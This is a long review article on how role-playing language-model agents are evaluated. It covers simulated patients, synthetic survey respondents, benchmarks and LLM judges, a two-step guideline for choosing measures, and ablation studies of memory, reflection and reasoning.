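# Evaluating role-playing language-model agents

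## What role-playing agents are and why they are hard to evaluate

A role-playing agent is a language model instructed to behave as a particular person, a fictional character or a kind of person, often with extra software for memory and planning. The role might be Socrates, a bank customer, a retired farmer answering an opinion poll or a patient with a cough. Wang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, distinguish these agents from ordinary chatbots by their purpose. A chatbot has to answer questions or complete tasks, whereas a role-playing agent also has to keep up a consistent personality and act in ways that fit it.

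Early computer characters, which predate language models, ran on rules and templates. The first virtual patients in medical schools followed scripted dialogue trees, which left students little room to ask questions in their own words. Language models made these scripts unnecessary, and computer characters found many more uses. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, has more than 25 million monthly users, according to a 2025 industry report cited by Wang and colleagues. Social scientists and market researchers have language models answer surveys in place of people; *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) calls these stand-ins "silicon samples". Companies test customer-service software on artificial customers, and medical students practise on artificial patients.

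### What an agent is made of

Medical schools have long hired actors to play patients so that students can practise taking a history, the interview in which a clinician finds out what is wrong. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) used ten language models in place of actors.

Each artificial patient starts from a persona, a description of the character the agent plays, which here is a structured form. One example lists a cough that brings up "gunk", high blood pressure, forty years of smoking and a job at a local grocery store. The form also includes instructions to open with the main complaint, bring up other symptoms only when asked or when they are relevant, and make up a suitable answer where the original case had none. When the clinician speaks, the software sends the model this form, the ten most recent messages and a running summary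 of the patient's state, including what the patient has and has not yet disclosed, and the model writes the reply. The software updates the summary every four clinician turns so that it retains early answers after they leave the ten-message window.

The agent design is everything around the model, including the persona's format, memory, planning and tools. Some designs are far more elaborate than a form and a summary. In 2023, Park and colleagues populated a simulated town, Smallville, with "generative agents". *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes these agents as observing, reflecting and planning to decide how to behave. The software stores observations as text, and the model draws broader conclusions from them and writes plans based on both. AIPatient, the system presented in *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*, splits the work of playing one patient among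 six cooperating agents, which look up facts in a database built from de-identified hospital records. It answered 94.15% of questions about the records correctly with all six agents, and did worse when some or all of them were missing.

*From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to give a model a persona: prompting and training. Prompting puts the persona into the text that the model reads before it replies, and this text can be as short as "You are a mathematician." Training changes the model itself, for instance by using a character's dialogue from novels or scripts as training data. A famous character may need little description because he already appears in the model's training data, while an invented patient is defined only by what the designer wrote down.

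Finally, there is the task, meaning what someone uses the agent for. It is easy to misjudge where the agent ends and the product around it begins. *Effect of Large Language Model–Powered Virtual Standardized Patients on History-Taking* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a teaching system in which one agent plays the patient, another scores the student and a third writes feedback. Students who had practised with it averaged 87.7 points out of 100 in a later examination with human actors, against 83.7 for matched students who had not. The students had chosen whether to take part, and matching can only partly correct for that. Even if the system caused the whole gap, the examination scores cannot show whether the patient or the feedback was responsible.

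### One person or a crowd

Surveys of the field sort role-playing agents along two dimensions. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation*, call them the simulation target (a specific individual, or a group and its typical members) and the simulation scale (one agent, or many that interact). The combinations look like this:

| | One agent | Many agents |
|---|---|---|
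| **Specific individuals** | A digital twin of one shopper, used to recommend products to her | The cast of a detective series, with its friendships and rivalries |
| **A kind of person or a group** | A "typical first-year student" who tries out a university website | A synthetic town in which opinions and rumours spread |

These categories overlap. Chen, Yao and colleagues list personas among the individual-focused agents, but soon afterwards describe them as generalising the traits of a group. A single agent can also combine several targets. In an example from Chen, Wang and colleagues, a philosophy tutor who plays Socrates is an ancient Greek philosopher (a type), Socrates (a known character) and a companion shaped by one student's conversations.

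The dimensions matter because they affect what an evaluator can compare an agent against. A digital twin's choices can be compared with those of the person it copies. A "typical student" represents a population whose members differ, so no single answer is right and the evaluator also has to check the spread of answers. With many agents, the evaluator has to examine their collective behaviour too. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) identifies an unstated assumption in most such projects, that sufficiently human-like individuals will produce realistic collective behaviour once connected. This is not guaranteed, because small errors that all the agents share, such as a slight excess of politeness, could add up to a town without quarrels. Scale alone does not guarantee realism either, even with the 500 million personas that *S²-MAS* (2026) offers for simulating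 whole societies.

### Benchmarks, judges and simulated users

A benchmark tests different agents on the same fixed material and scores them by the same rule. *MOA* (2025) describes PersonaGym, a benchmark for role-playing, as requiring agents to choose an action in a given situation, justify an action, speak in a way that suits the persona, answer direct questions about themselves consistently, and respond to provocation without becoming toxic.

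Human raters are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the conversation and a set of written criteria, then grades a reply, say from 1 to 5, or picks the better of two. Its scores depend on how well the criteria are written. A reward model is instead trained on human ratings to predict how a person would rate a new reply, so its scores depend on whose ratings it learned from. Evaluators need to test how closely either model agrees with people before relying on its scores.

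Conversations also need a second speaker. A simulated user is a language model that plays the person talking to the agent under test, such as a student questioning an artificial patient. It is therefore a role-playing agent too, and can be flawed. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reviews earlier findings that simulated users are too cooperative and that simulated participants know more than the people they represent. An agent may do well with such a partner because the conversation is easier than one with a real person.

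### Fitting the part, resembling people and doing the job

Suppose a medical school builds a simulated patient, a 58-year-old bus driver whose chest feels tight when he climbs stairs. The persona describes him as talkative and open. The agent never contradicts the persona, and experienced clinicians who read the transcripts say he resembles many patients they have met. When a student asks what brings him in today, he tells her about the tightness, the stairs, his father's heart attack and the tablets he stopped taking in spring. Students enjoy practising with him. After a month, they have learned to expect a full history from one friendly question. They then miss the family history of a patient who would have mentioned his father only if asked.

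This agent has character fidelity, since its words and actions fit the persona, and human-likeness, since talkative patients do behave this way. It lacks task success, because it was meant to teach history-taking and it taught a bad habit. The case is invented, but *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) lists oversharing and too little variety in behaviour as the most frequent problems with simulated patients. A character-fidelity score would not detect the fault in the bus driver, because it measures how well the agent matches its persona, and here the persona is the mistake.

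Conversely, an unrealistic agent can still help students learn. An agent playing a bus driver might speak in stiff, complete sentences and get his own age wrong, yet reveal each fact only when asked the right question. Students might find him wooden but do better in their examination. Medical teachers already accept unrealistic training aids. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* gives the example of chicken breast, which instructors use to teach ultrasound-guided access to blood vessels. It looks nothing like a patient but has the physical properties the exercise needs.

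Character fidelity and human-likeness are also separate qualities, and an agent can have one without the other. Suppose a polling firm asks an agent to answer as a seventy-year-old farmer and gets natural, slightly grumpy answers that a thirty-year-old office worker might have given. The answers sound human but don't fit the persona. Another agent, playing a customer who worries about money and loves her garden, mentions both in every reply. This matches the persona, but people don't normally talk that way. *Back in Style* (2026) found that describing personas by concrete rates of stylistic features, instead of general adjectives, made simulated users more faithful and easier to tell apart in six of ten models, but it cautions that a faithful user is not necessarily a natural one.

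Human-likeness also differs from believability, which is an observer's impression that a person could have behaved this way. Believability is the weaker standard, but even a measured match with human behaviour can mislead if it rests on averages. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) makes this point about sales conversations. In an invented example, half of real customers buy and half leave, and 60% of those who leave voice doubts about the price, compared with 20% of those who buy. A simulator in which 40% of each group voices doubts would match the overall rate but be useless for teaching a sales agent to tell the groups apart by those doubts.

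*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three questions separate and shows how much their answers can differ. The researchers trained a model to play customers who receive marketing calls about financial products. They scored how natural its speech was, how well it kept to the customer's profile and to an assigned topic, and how much difficulty it caused a fixed customer-service agent, since these customers are meant to expose the agent's weaknesses.

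- On natural speech the trained model reached 4.97 out of 5.
- On the match with the profile it scored 0.93 out of 1, while no general-purpose model exceeded 0.84.
- On the assigned topic GPT-5 was ahead, complying in 62% of cases against 52%.
- The customer-service agent earned 3.49 points when facing the trained model's customers and between 4.18 and 4.45 when facing those of the general-purpose models, which were fluent and too easy to deal with.

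Some of these results are more trustworthy than others. Li and colleagues had rewarded the model during training for natural speech and for matching the profile, using the same criteria as in the final test, so high marks on those criteria are partly a result of that training. The agent's score was not among the rewards, so it is more informative. Even so, a low score shows only that the agent struggled, and a customer who was merely confusing might have had the same effect.

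More often, a study answers only one of the questions. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues measured how closely artificial patients resembled actors in wording, emotion and many other respects, and they warn that resemblance is not evidence of clinical correctness or educational value. Dang, Luong and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–powered virtual standardized patients in teaching history-taking skills to medical students*, measured how well students learned. In their randomised trial with 67 students, those who had practised with AI patients averaged 6.5 out of 10 in the later examination and those who had practised with actors averaged 6.3, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial is small, and it did not measure whether the AI patients behaved like the actors. Because the two studies tested different systems, together they still don't answer both questions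 for any one system.

### Why one test cannot serve them all

Chen, Yao and colleagues reviewed the literature to draw up a guideline for choosing measures. They attribute much of the difficulty of evaluating role-playing agents to how varied the tasks and the agents are.

What counts as good role-play depends on the task. For Li and colleagues, a good customer is a difficult one, but a companion app would lose users if its characters wore them out. PersonaGym gives higher marks to replies that avoid toxicity. That suits a consumer product, but a historian who wants a faithful portrait of a demagogue would have to treat a high mark as a bad sign. Standards can also differ within one profession. In *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve medical students and ran design workshops with them. The students wanted a patient for examination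 practice to behave differently from one for open-ended exploration, and they judged realism by whether the simulation matched what they were practising. The sample was small and the study did not measure learning, but the students' request makes sense because an examination has to treat every candidate alike, which requires fixed rules about what the patient reveals and when. The talkative bus driver might do no harm in an exercise where the student practises calming a worried man rather than getting the facts out of him.

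Role-playing agents differ in how much they are told about the person they play. Chen, Yao and colleagues note that a persona may be one sentence or the record of a two-hour interview. Such differences can have a very large effect. Li and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of the same base model and measured each one's perplexity on real customers' replies. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. It was 58.5 when the model had only the conversation so far, 22.2 when it also had a profile of the customer, and 17.5 when a description of the customer's likely business concerns was added. The drop may somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers derived their profiles from recorded calls, and a summary of a call can reveal what the customer is about to say.

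Memory can matter as much as the persona. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a system with a specially trained memory model of 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored higher on role-playing quality than rivals that ran on models with 685 billion. If two teams each publish a score for their own Socrates, the better score may come from a stronger model, a fuller biography or a better way of remembering the conversation, and readers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

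## Choosing what to measure

An evaluator has to decide which qualities to score before comparing two versions of Socrates or looking for the fault in the talkative bus driver. Chen, Yao and colleagues argue that researchers often make this choice arbitrarily, which makes their results hard to compare. Their 2025 guideline bases the choice on what the agent's persona contains and what the agent is for.

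### What earlier surveys leave open

Chen, Yao and colleagues review two 2024 surveys of social simulation that sort measures by whether a formula, a human rater or an LLM judge does the scoring. This classification helps with planning and budgets, but it does not specify what the scorer should look for.

Other surveys start from the persona. Chen, Wang and colleagues distinguish among demographic personas, which draw on statistical stereotypes of a group; well-established characters; and individualized personas, which develop through one user's conversations. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024) separates role-playing, in which the model takes on a persona, from personalization, in which the model adapts to its user's persona. These divisions help an evaluator find something to compare the agent with, such as a novel or a user's history, but they help less in deciding whether accuracy matters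 more than charm.

Some authors list the desired qualities directly. CharacterEval, a benchmark of 1,785 conversations with 77 characters from Chinese novels and scripts, has 13 measures under four headings, which Wang and colleagues give as dialogue ability, role consistency, role-playing appeal and a personality test. The list suits entertainment, but appeal is irrelevant in a simulated patient and might even be a fault if students are supposed to practise on someone unpleasant.

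### The two-step guideline

Chen, Yao and colleagues based their guideline on what other researchers had measured. They searched four databases for papers from January 2021 to December 2024 and found 1,676, the number given in their abstract. Removing duplicates left 1,573, screening titles and abstracts left 163, and reading the full texts left the 122 they used for the guideline. Two researchers independently coded the same fifth of these papers, agreed on categories, then divided the rest and checked each other's work. A third reviewed the result. The team settled disagreements by discussion and reported no agreement statistic.

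The coding produced six agent attributes (kinds of information in a persona), seven task attributes (kinds of use) and seven families of measures:

- Performance measures assess how well the agent carries out its task, for instance how accurately it predicts an answer.
- Psychological measures cover the agent's personality, emotions and self-awareness, and also people's psychological responses to it.
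- External alignment is agreement with something outside the agent, such as known facts, human behaviour or human judgement.
- Internal consistency is the fit between the agent's behaviour, its assigned traits and the context.
- Social and decision-making measures track negotiations, conflicts, markets and the like.
- Content and textual measures concern the quality, coherence and variety of the text.
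- Bias, fairness and ethics measures look for stereotypes and for extreme or unbalanced content.

These families do not correspond one-to-one with character fidelity, human-likeness and task success. External alignment, for example, includes both checking Socrates' statements against his biography, which measures character fidelity, and comparing simulated shoppers with real ones, which measures human-likeness.

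Each family can include agent-oriented measures, which concern the portrayal itself, and task-oriented measures, which concern what the agent is used for. A psychological measure of a tutor agent might be the personality the agent displays (agent-oriented) or how much its students trust it (task-oriented).

In step one, the evaluator lists what the persona contains and looks up the agent-oriented families for each attribute.

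| Agent attribute | Examples | Agent-oriented families |
|---|---|---|
| Activity history | Backstory, schedule, browsing history | External alignment; internal consistency; content and textual |
| Belief and value | Political leaning, religion, attitudes | Psychological; bias, fairness and ethics |
| Demographic information | Name, age, career, income | Psychological; internal consistency; external alignment |
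| Psychological traits | Personality, interests, emotions | Psychological; internal consistency; content and textual |
| Skill and expertise | Knowledge level, technical proficiency | External alignment; internal consistency; content and textual |
| Social relationships | Parenting style, dealings with other players | Psychological; external alignment; social and decision-making |

In step two, the evaluator identifies the task and looks up the task-oriented families.

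| Task | What the agents simulate | Task-oriented families |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated individuals | Particular people or groups, such as users | Psychological; performance; internal consistency |
| Simulated society | Cooperation, competition, communication | Social and decision-making; performance; psychological |
| Opinion dynamics | Political views, legal perspectives, social media | Performance; external alignment; bias, fairness and ethics |
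| Decision making | Choices in investment, public policy or games | Social and decision-making; performance; psychological |
| Psychological experiments | Personality, ethics, emotions, mental health | Psychological; content and textual; performance |
| Educational training | Teachers and learners | Psychological; performance; content and textual |
| Writing | Readers or characters | Content and textual; psychological; performance |

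The tables list only families of measures, so the evaluator still has to pick a particular measure from each. Chen, Yao and colleagues provide a long glossary of measures to choose from, with the papers that used them. They also tell evaluators to repeat both steps as the work goes on, because a poor result may lead the designer to change the persona or narrow the task, and the new version may need different measures.

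### The good case and the flawed case

Chen, Yao and colleagues illustrate the guideline with two existing projects. The good case is Generative Agents, the study behind the simulated town of Smallville. Its personas contain demographic information, activity history and social relationships, and its task is a simulated society. The reviewers sort its measures as follows:

- Agent-oriented: memory and plans count as internal consistency, self-knowledge as both internal consistency and content and textual, reactions as external alignment, and reflections as psychological.
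- Task-oriented: response accuracy counts as performance, relationship formation as psychological, and information diffusion and coordination as social and decision-making.

They conclude that this selection "perfectly aligns" with their guideline, but the same paper's glossary classifies the measures differently. It lists self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections as parts of a single believability measure, which belongs to external alignment. Relationship formation is a social measure. Response accuracy means that human evaluators ranked the agents' answers by how believable they were, which is not what most readers would understand by accuracy. If the glossary is right, the Smallville study covered one of the four families that step one would recommend for its demographic information and activity history, and one of the three from step two. Whether the good case follows the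 guideline therefore depends on how the measures are labeled, and the labels are inconsistent even within this paper.

The flawed case is *A Generative Social World for Embodied AI*, a submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Its agents had names, ages, occupations, personalities, hobbies, relationships and daily schedules, and they planned routes and ran election campaigns. The submission measured the share of agents that arrived, the time they took and the alignment of campaign strategies. According to Chen, Yao and colleagues, it had no agent-oriented measures, so it didn't test whether agents behaved in line with their assigned personalities. They classify its tasks as decision making and opinion dynamics, which together call for five families of measures. The submission covered two of these, with arrival rate and time as performance measures and strategy alignment as a measure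 of external alignment. It lacked the other three: psychological measures, social and decision-making measures, and bias measures.

This diagnosis is reasonable, since a project that gives its agents personalities and friendships should check that these make a difference, but the supporting evidence is weaker. Chen, Yao and colleagues quote the conference's reviewers, who complained about thin detail on how the relationships formed, missing election results and a three-dimensional environment that the election did not seem to need. An earlier version of their paper also quotes a complaint that there were almost no quantitative experiments. In none of these comments did the reviewers ask for a psychological or bias measure. A much simpler rule, to report results for every task a paper claims to address, would have met the complaint about the election results.

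### Taking the bus driver through both steps

The simulated bus driver from the medical school makes a harder test, because his fault is already known: he overshares.

His age and job are demographic information, and his talkativeness is a psychological trait. No row covers his illness specifically, but the tightness on the stairs and the abandoned tablets can go under activity history, which includes a character's backstory. His father's heart attack involves a relative, but it is a medical fact, so measures of social relationships would not help with it. Step one then gives four families: psychological, internal consistency, external alignment, and content and textual.

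For step two, the obvious row is educational training, although Chen, Yao and colleagues define this as simulating teachers and learners, and a patient is neither. It gives psychological, performance, and content and textual measures. The evaluator might turn these families into the following tests:

| Family | A possible test | Would it expose the oversharing? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency (step one) | Does he give the same account of his tablets early and late in the conversation? | No |
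| External alignment (step one) | Do his statements agree with the case record? | No |
| Psychological (step one) | Does he come across as talkative and open? | No, he is meant to |
| Content and textual (both steps) | Do his replies read like ordinary speech? | No |
| Psychological (step two) | Do students enjoy and trust the exercise? | No, they like him |
| Performance (step two) | Do students later take better histories from human actors? | Yes |

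Only the last test would detect the problem, and the evaluator would have to think of it without help. For educational training, the glossary's performance measures are the density of knowledge-building messages in a dialogue, the effectiveness of a teacher's questions, and a before-and-after check of how well agents organise work among themselves. None of these is a learner's score in a later examination, which both He and colleagues and Dang and colleagues measured, so an evaluator who followed the guideline and chose message density would miss the problem.

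Measures from recent patient simulators might not do better. *TeleMedBench* (2026), which tests AI doctors on simulated patients, checks the patients for factual accuracy and agenda completion. A reply is accurate if it makes at least one statement that can be compared with the case record and no such statement contradicts the record. Agenda completion is the share of assigned tasks the patient carries out, such as disclosing a fact, asking a question or sharing an attachment. The bus driver could do well on both measures because he discloses everything without contradicting his record.

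Another measure might even give the bus driver a higher score for his fault. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) describes an artificial patient for the objective structured clinical examination, a practical test in which students interview people playing patients. An LLM judge checks everything the patient said, marks each item of information as mentioned or not, and reports the percentage mentioned. A low percentage could reveal a patient who withholds or forgets his symptoms, but the bus driver would score close to 100%. The judge's other measure, response relevance, is whether the patient's replies suit the physician's questions and the patient's information sheet. This is closer to the problem, but a judge might well consider a father's heart attack relevant to a question about chest tightness.

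The instruction to repeat the steps is more useful here than the tables. Once the designer sees the fault in the examination results, he or she can add a rule to the persona that the character mentions his father only when someone asks about his family. The evaluator can then count how many facts the character reveals before a question calls for them. This count measures internal consistency, but the persona must contain the rule first.

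A new use also requires a new choice of measures, even if the simulated patient stays the same. *PatientHub* (2026), a software framework for patient simulation, lists three uses: training and assessing clinicians, testing other AI systems, and generating synthetic conversations as data. If the hospital now wants the bus driver to test an AI doctor, student learning no longer matters, but the doctor's score is a poor measure of the patient's quality. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated patients with depression, describes how this problem arises in counselling. Researchers often evaluate simulations by how effective the counselling appears, but the patients can be too cooperative and improve rapidly, which raises the score. For patients that train novice counsellors, it reports that evaluators typically look at alignment with the profile, realism and training utility. These are close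 to character fidelity, human-likeness and task success, and would probably have led the medical school to the right test sooner than seven families did.

### What the tables rest on

Chen, Yao and colleagues recommend the families of measures that researchers have used most often. Results are easier to compare when studies in the same area use the same measures, and a list of common practice can remind an evaluator of something forgotten. But frequent use is no evidence that a measure is valid, meaning that it captures the quality it is meant to. Researchers may choose a measure because it is inexpensive or because the last paper used it.

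Word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which the glossary lists as content and textual measures, rate a reply by the words and phrases it shares with a reference reply. If the reference is "I get a squeezing feeling when I climb" and the bus driver says "My chest goes tight on the stairs", his answer is equally good but scores almost nothing. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026), a survey of language models in mental health, reports that researchers widely use such scores for reproducibility, but that the scores correlate poorly with therapeutic quality.

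The tables also give less specific guidance than they seem to. Performance appears in all seven rows of the task table and psychological measures in six. Psychological experiments, educational training and writing list the same three families of measures in a different order, so an evaluator gets the same advice for a simulated patient and for an imaginary reader of a novel. The families are so broad that two studies can both follow the guideline and produce results that can't be compared. Under psychological measures, for example, one study might report an agent's score on a personality questionnaire and the other how much the agent's students enjoyed the training.

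Some rows of the lookup table are based on few glossary entries, and one is hard to reconcile with the glossary. For skill and expertise, the glossary has four entries, which come from two papers. For demographic information it has thirty: seven for internal consistency, six each for bias and content, five for psychological metrics, four for performance and two for external alignment. Yet the table includes external alignment among the top three for demographic information and leaves out bias. The table comes from a chart of proportions, which may count something other than glossary entries, so the mismatch doesn't prove an error. Still, an evaluator who relied on that row might not test for bias, even though a persona that consists of an age, a sex and a nationality is an obvious place to look for stereotypes.

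For the social relationships row, Chen, Yao and colleagues found no established agent-oriented measures, so they derived three families of measures from social exchange theory, which explains relationships as exchanges of resources and favours. They say so in the text, although the table's caption describes all its contents as frequently used. Their suggestion is plausible, but the measures are not in common use and have not been tested. The glossary's citations are not always usable either. The source it gives for a measure called "converged price" is a paper on finite element methods, a technique for solving equations in physics and engineering, so anyone borrowing a measure should check the original study first.

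The choice of papers also limits the guideline. The search ended in December 2024, and the researchers excluded agents that serve mainly as chatbots, assistants for specific tasks or evaluators, as well as agents restricted to a fixed set of actions. The search terms also required the phrase "human behavior" and a word beginning with "cognit". These rules make sense for a review of simulated human thinking, but they leave out much of the work on companion characters, which are among the most popular role-playing agents. The tables may therefore not reflect how companion apps are evaluated.

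Finally, the two case studies are retrospective, since Chen, Yao and colleagues already knew how people had received both projects when they applied the guideline to them. The Smallville study is also a source for the glossary, so its measures helped produce the pattern that it then matched. The published paper presents the cases as a demonstration of feasibility, not superiority, and they can't support more than that. A real test would have some teams choose measures with the guideline and others without it, then compare how well each set predicts an agent's later success with users.

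In *Psychometrically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Personas*, Xiong starts from the quality of the measurement. Psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological traits, requires evidence that a test is valid and that it is reliable, meaning it gives stable results. One problem Xiong considers is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. An agent told to be rude might still describe itself as considerate on a questionnaire, and its score would then be a poor guide to its conduct. Xiong proposes combining validated survey questions with behavioural tasks and checks on the model's internal activity.

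Reliability is easier to establish than validity. In *Beyond Prompt* (2026), five graduate students rated conversations with simulated patients who had cognitive impairments. They first scored practice cases and discussed their differences until they agreed. Their later agreement, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.84 for fidelity and 0.71 and 0.75 for two other measures. The students evidently applied the criteria in much the same way, but their agreement can't establish validity, which depends on whether a neurologist would find the simulated patients realistic.

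### Why no single score will do

Chen, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some approaches, and they describe their pairings as a starting point, not as standards that others must follow. In an earlier version, they also say that existing measures may not be enough for every specialised use. They reject a universal set of measures because different uses depend on different qualities. Believable emotion is essential in a psychological study but secondary in an economic model, while a simulation for policymakers has to remain robust when the policy changes.

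Averaging several measures into one score requires choosing weights, which depend on the intended use and can't be seen in the score itself. Suppose one simulated patient scores 0.95 for factual accuracy and 0.50 for withholding facts until asked, and another scores 0.80 and 0.90. With equal weights, the second patient has the higher average, 0.85 to 0.73. If accuracy counts three times as much, the first does, 0.84 to 0.83. A medical school teaching students to ask good questions would want the second patient, while a team that needs accurate records for a dataset might prefer the first.

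Internal consistency looks like the best candidate for a universal minimum standard, but even it has exceptions. A patient with memory loss ought to forget what he said ten minutes ago, so a test that penalises every contradiction would favour an agent that plays him badly. The agent should still be consistent with the persona, which in this case means sometimes contradicting itself in conversation. Only someone who knows the purpose of the exercise can write a criterion that allows for this.

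*TRACE Bench* (2026) gives another reason to fit the measures to the case. A fixed list of criteria forces the judge to score qualities for which the conversation contains no evidence, a problem the paper calls evaluation blindness. If a student never asks the bus driver about his family, any mark for how he talks about his father is a guess. The guideline does not prevent this, because it selects measures based on the persona and the task before the conversation. Evaluators therefore need to let a judge answer "no evidence", or make sure the test conversation raises every topic they intend to score.

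*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) questions whether an agent can be scored separately from its user. The two create the conversation together, and people want different things from it, so the paper evaluates particular user-agent pairs instead of producing one ranking for everybody. This makes sense for companions, since one person's ideal character may bore another, but less sense for examinations, which have to treat candidates alike.

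*RoleCDE* (2026) describes a shift in the field from surface fidelity, which covers style, traits and knowledge, to deep fidelity, which concerns how an agent reasons and decides. The seven families do not make this distinction. A miser who complains about prices but gives generously to every stranger has surface fidelity without deep fidelity. Under the guideline, his speech and his spending could both count as internal consistency, so an evaluator who took one measure from that family might test only the speech. A sensible amendment would be to take one measure of each kind of fidelity.

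Researchers have cited the guideline, but there is little sign that anyone has tested it. Ferrag and colleagues (2025) summarise it, largely in the guideline's own terms, in their review of AI agents, *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) lists it in its references. Neither citation is evidence that the two steps lead to better measures. For now, evaluators can use the tables to check for omissions after writing down what the agent is for and what failure would look like.

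## Separating the effect of agent design from that of the model

Any test of a role-playing agent measures a model and an agent design together, even if a leaderboard lists only the model's name. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) call this pairing an "agent configuration".

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between having a memory and having none is often larger than the gap between models. In one example, agents working on linked tasks spread over several sessions completed over 80% with an active memory and roughly 45% with only a long context window. To learn whether a particular role-playing agent benefits in the same way, an evaluator has to keep the model fixed and change one part of the design at a time, for example by removing a component to see what it contributed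 (an ablation).

### The Smallville ablation

*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) reports an ablation that is still a useful template. The study ran 25 agents through two simulated days in the town of Smallville, then interviewed them about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to surprises (such as their breakfast burning) and their broader reflections. Four versions of each agent answered the questions. A crowdworker also answered in each agent's voice, after watching a replay of its life and inspecting its memory.

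One hundred evaluators each watched the replay of one agent and ranked the five sets of answers from most to least believable. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system designed for multiplayer games. It treats each ranking as the result of a five-player game and estimates each player's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate.

| Version | Rating | Uncertainty |
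|---|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 | 0.72 |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 | 0.69 |
| No reflections, plans or observations | 21.21 | 0.70 |

A Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether ranks differ between groups by more than chance, showed a significant difference (H = 150.29, p < 0.001). Dunn tests then compared the versions pair by pair, with a Holm–Bonferroni correction because making ten comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. Every pair differed significantly except the crowdworkers and the version with no memory at all.

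Park and colleagues put the gap between the full and the barest version at 8.16 standard deviations. The standard deviation here is TrueSkill's uncertainty about a rating, which tends to shrink as rankings accumulate, and not the variation in people's judgements. Win rates are easier to interpret. Under TrueSkill's default settings, these ratings imply that the full version would outrank the barest one about 93% of the time and the version without reflections about 69% of the time. The choice of test is also debatable. Kruskal–Wallis assumes independent groups, but each evaluator ranked all five versions, which is the situation the Friedman test is designed for. The choice probably doesn't matter with differences this large, but it could if the versions were closer.

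Park and colleagues removed components cumulatively, so the effect of losing plans is known only for agents that had already lost their reflections. They did not rerun the town for each version, because the simulations would have diverged. Instead, the reduced versions answered from memories that the full version had gathered, which probably makes the measured differences too small. The memory survey reports that agents without reflection degenerated into repetitive behaviour within 48 simulated hours, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

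The agents' win over the crowdworkers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Four of the 25 workers wrote such poor answers that other workers had to replace them, and the researchers meant the condition as a basic standard of competence, not the best that people can do. Believable answers could also be false, as when an agent called Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) counts believability rankings among heuristic forms of validation, which carry no statistical guarantee that results from agents will hold for people. The experiment also did not vary the underlying model, so it cannot show whether reflections would help another model as much.

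### Reasoning before acting

Reasoning before replying does not always make a model better at role-playing. Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, tested 24 models on six benchmarks. For 17 of the models, they compared direct replies with chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers in character. They conclude that chain-of-thought tends to lower scores on four of the benchmarks and raise them on two.

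The four losses vary widely. On CroSS-MR, a multiple-choice test about characters' motives, average accuracy across the 17 models fell from 52.5% to 42.8%, and 16 of them did worse. On CharacterEval, the average fell only from 2.53 to 2.52, and seven of the 17 did better. Feng and colleagues give no error bars, so there is little reason to count CharacterEval as a loss. Of the two gains, the one on RoleBench is also doubtful, because RoleBench relies on ROUGE, a word-overlap score.

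To explain the losses, the researchers read 50 cases per benchmark in which one model had done worse with reasoning. They found that the model's attention was split between reasoning and acting, and that its style became more formal and orderly. Since they read only failures, they could not tell how often reasoning had improved a reply. They also concluded that models trained specifically for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, are unsuitable for role-play. That conclusion has less support, because those models differ from the others in many ways besides reasoning, and all the models tested are now several generations old.

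*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison, using seven models that offer both a reasoning and a non-reasoning mode. An LLM judge scored how faithfully they played characters ranging from heroes to villains. Reasoning left the average score for heroes unchanged at 3.23 and lowered the averages for the other groups by 0.02 to 0.05. Individual models' scores changed more, some rising and others falling. For selfish characters, Qwen3-Max's score fell from 2.53 to 2.18 with reasoning, while Grok 4 Fast's rose from 2.53 to 2.67. An evaluator therefore can't assume that reasoning helps or hurts a given agent. The kind of reasoning may also matter. *Character-R1* (2026) trains models to reason in role, a direction that Feng and colleagues had proposed.

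### Memory limited to what a character could know

*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and varied the memory, aiming to stop characters from knowing things they could not have learned. For example, a model with access to all of *A Study in Scarlet* might let Inspector Lestrade confirm a deduction that Holmes made while Lestrade was elsewhere. The paper's system, ReverieMem, labels each stored fact with the characters who could know it, and an agent can retrieve only the facts labelled for its character.

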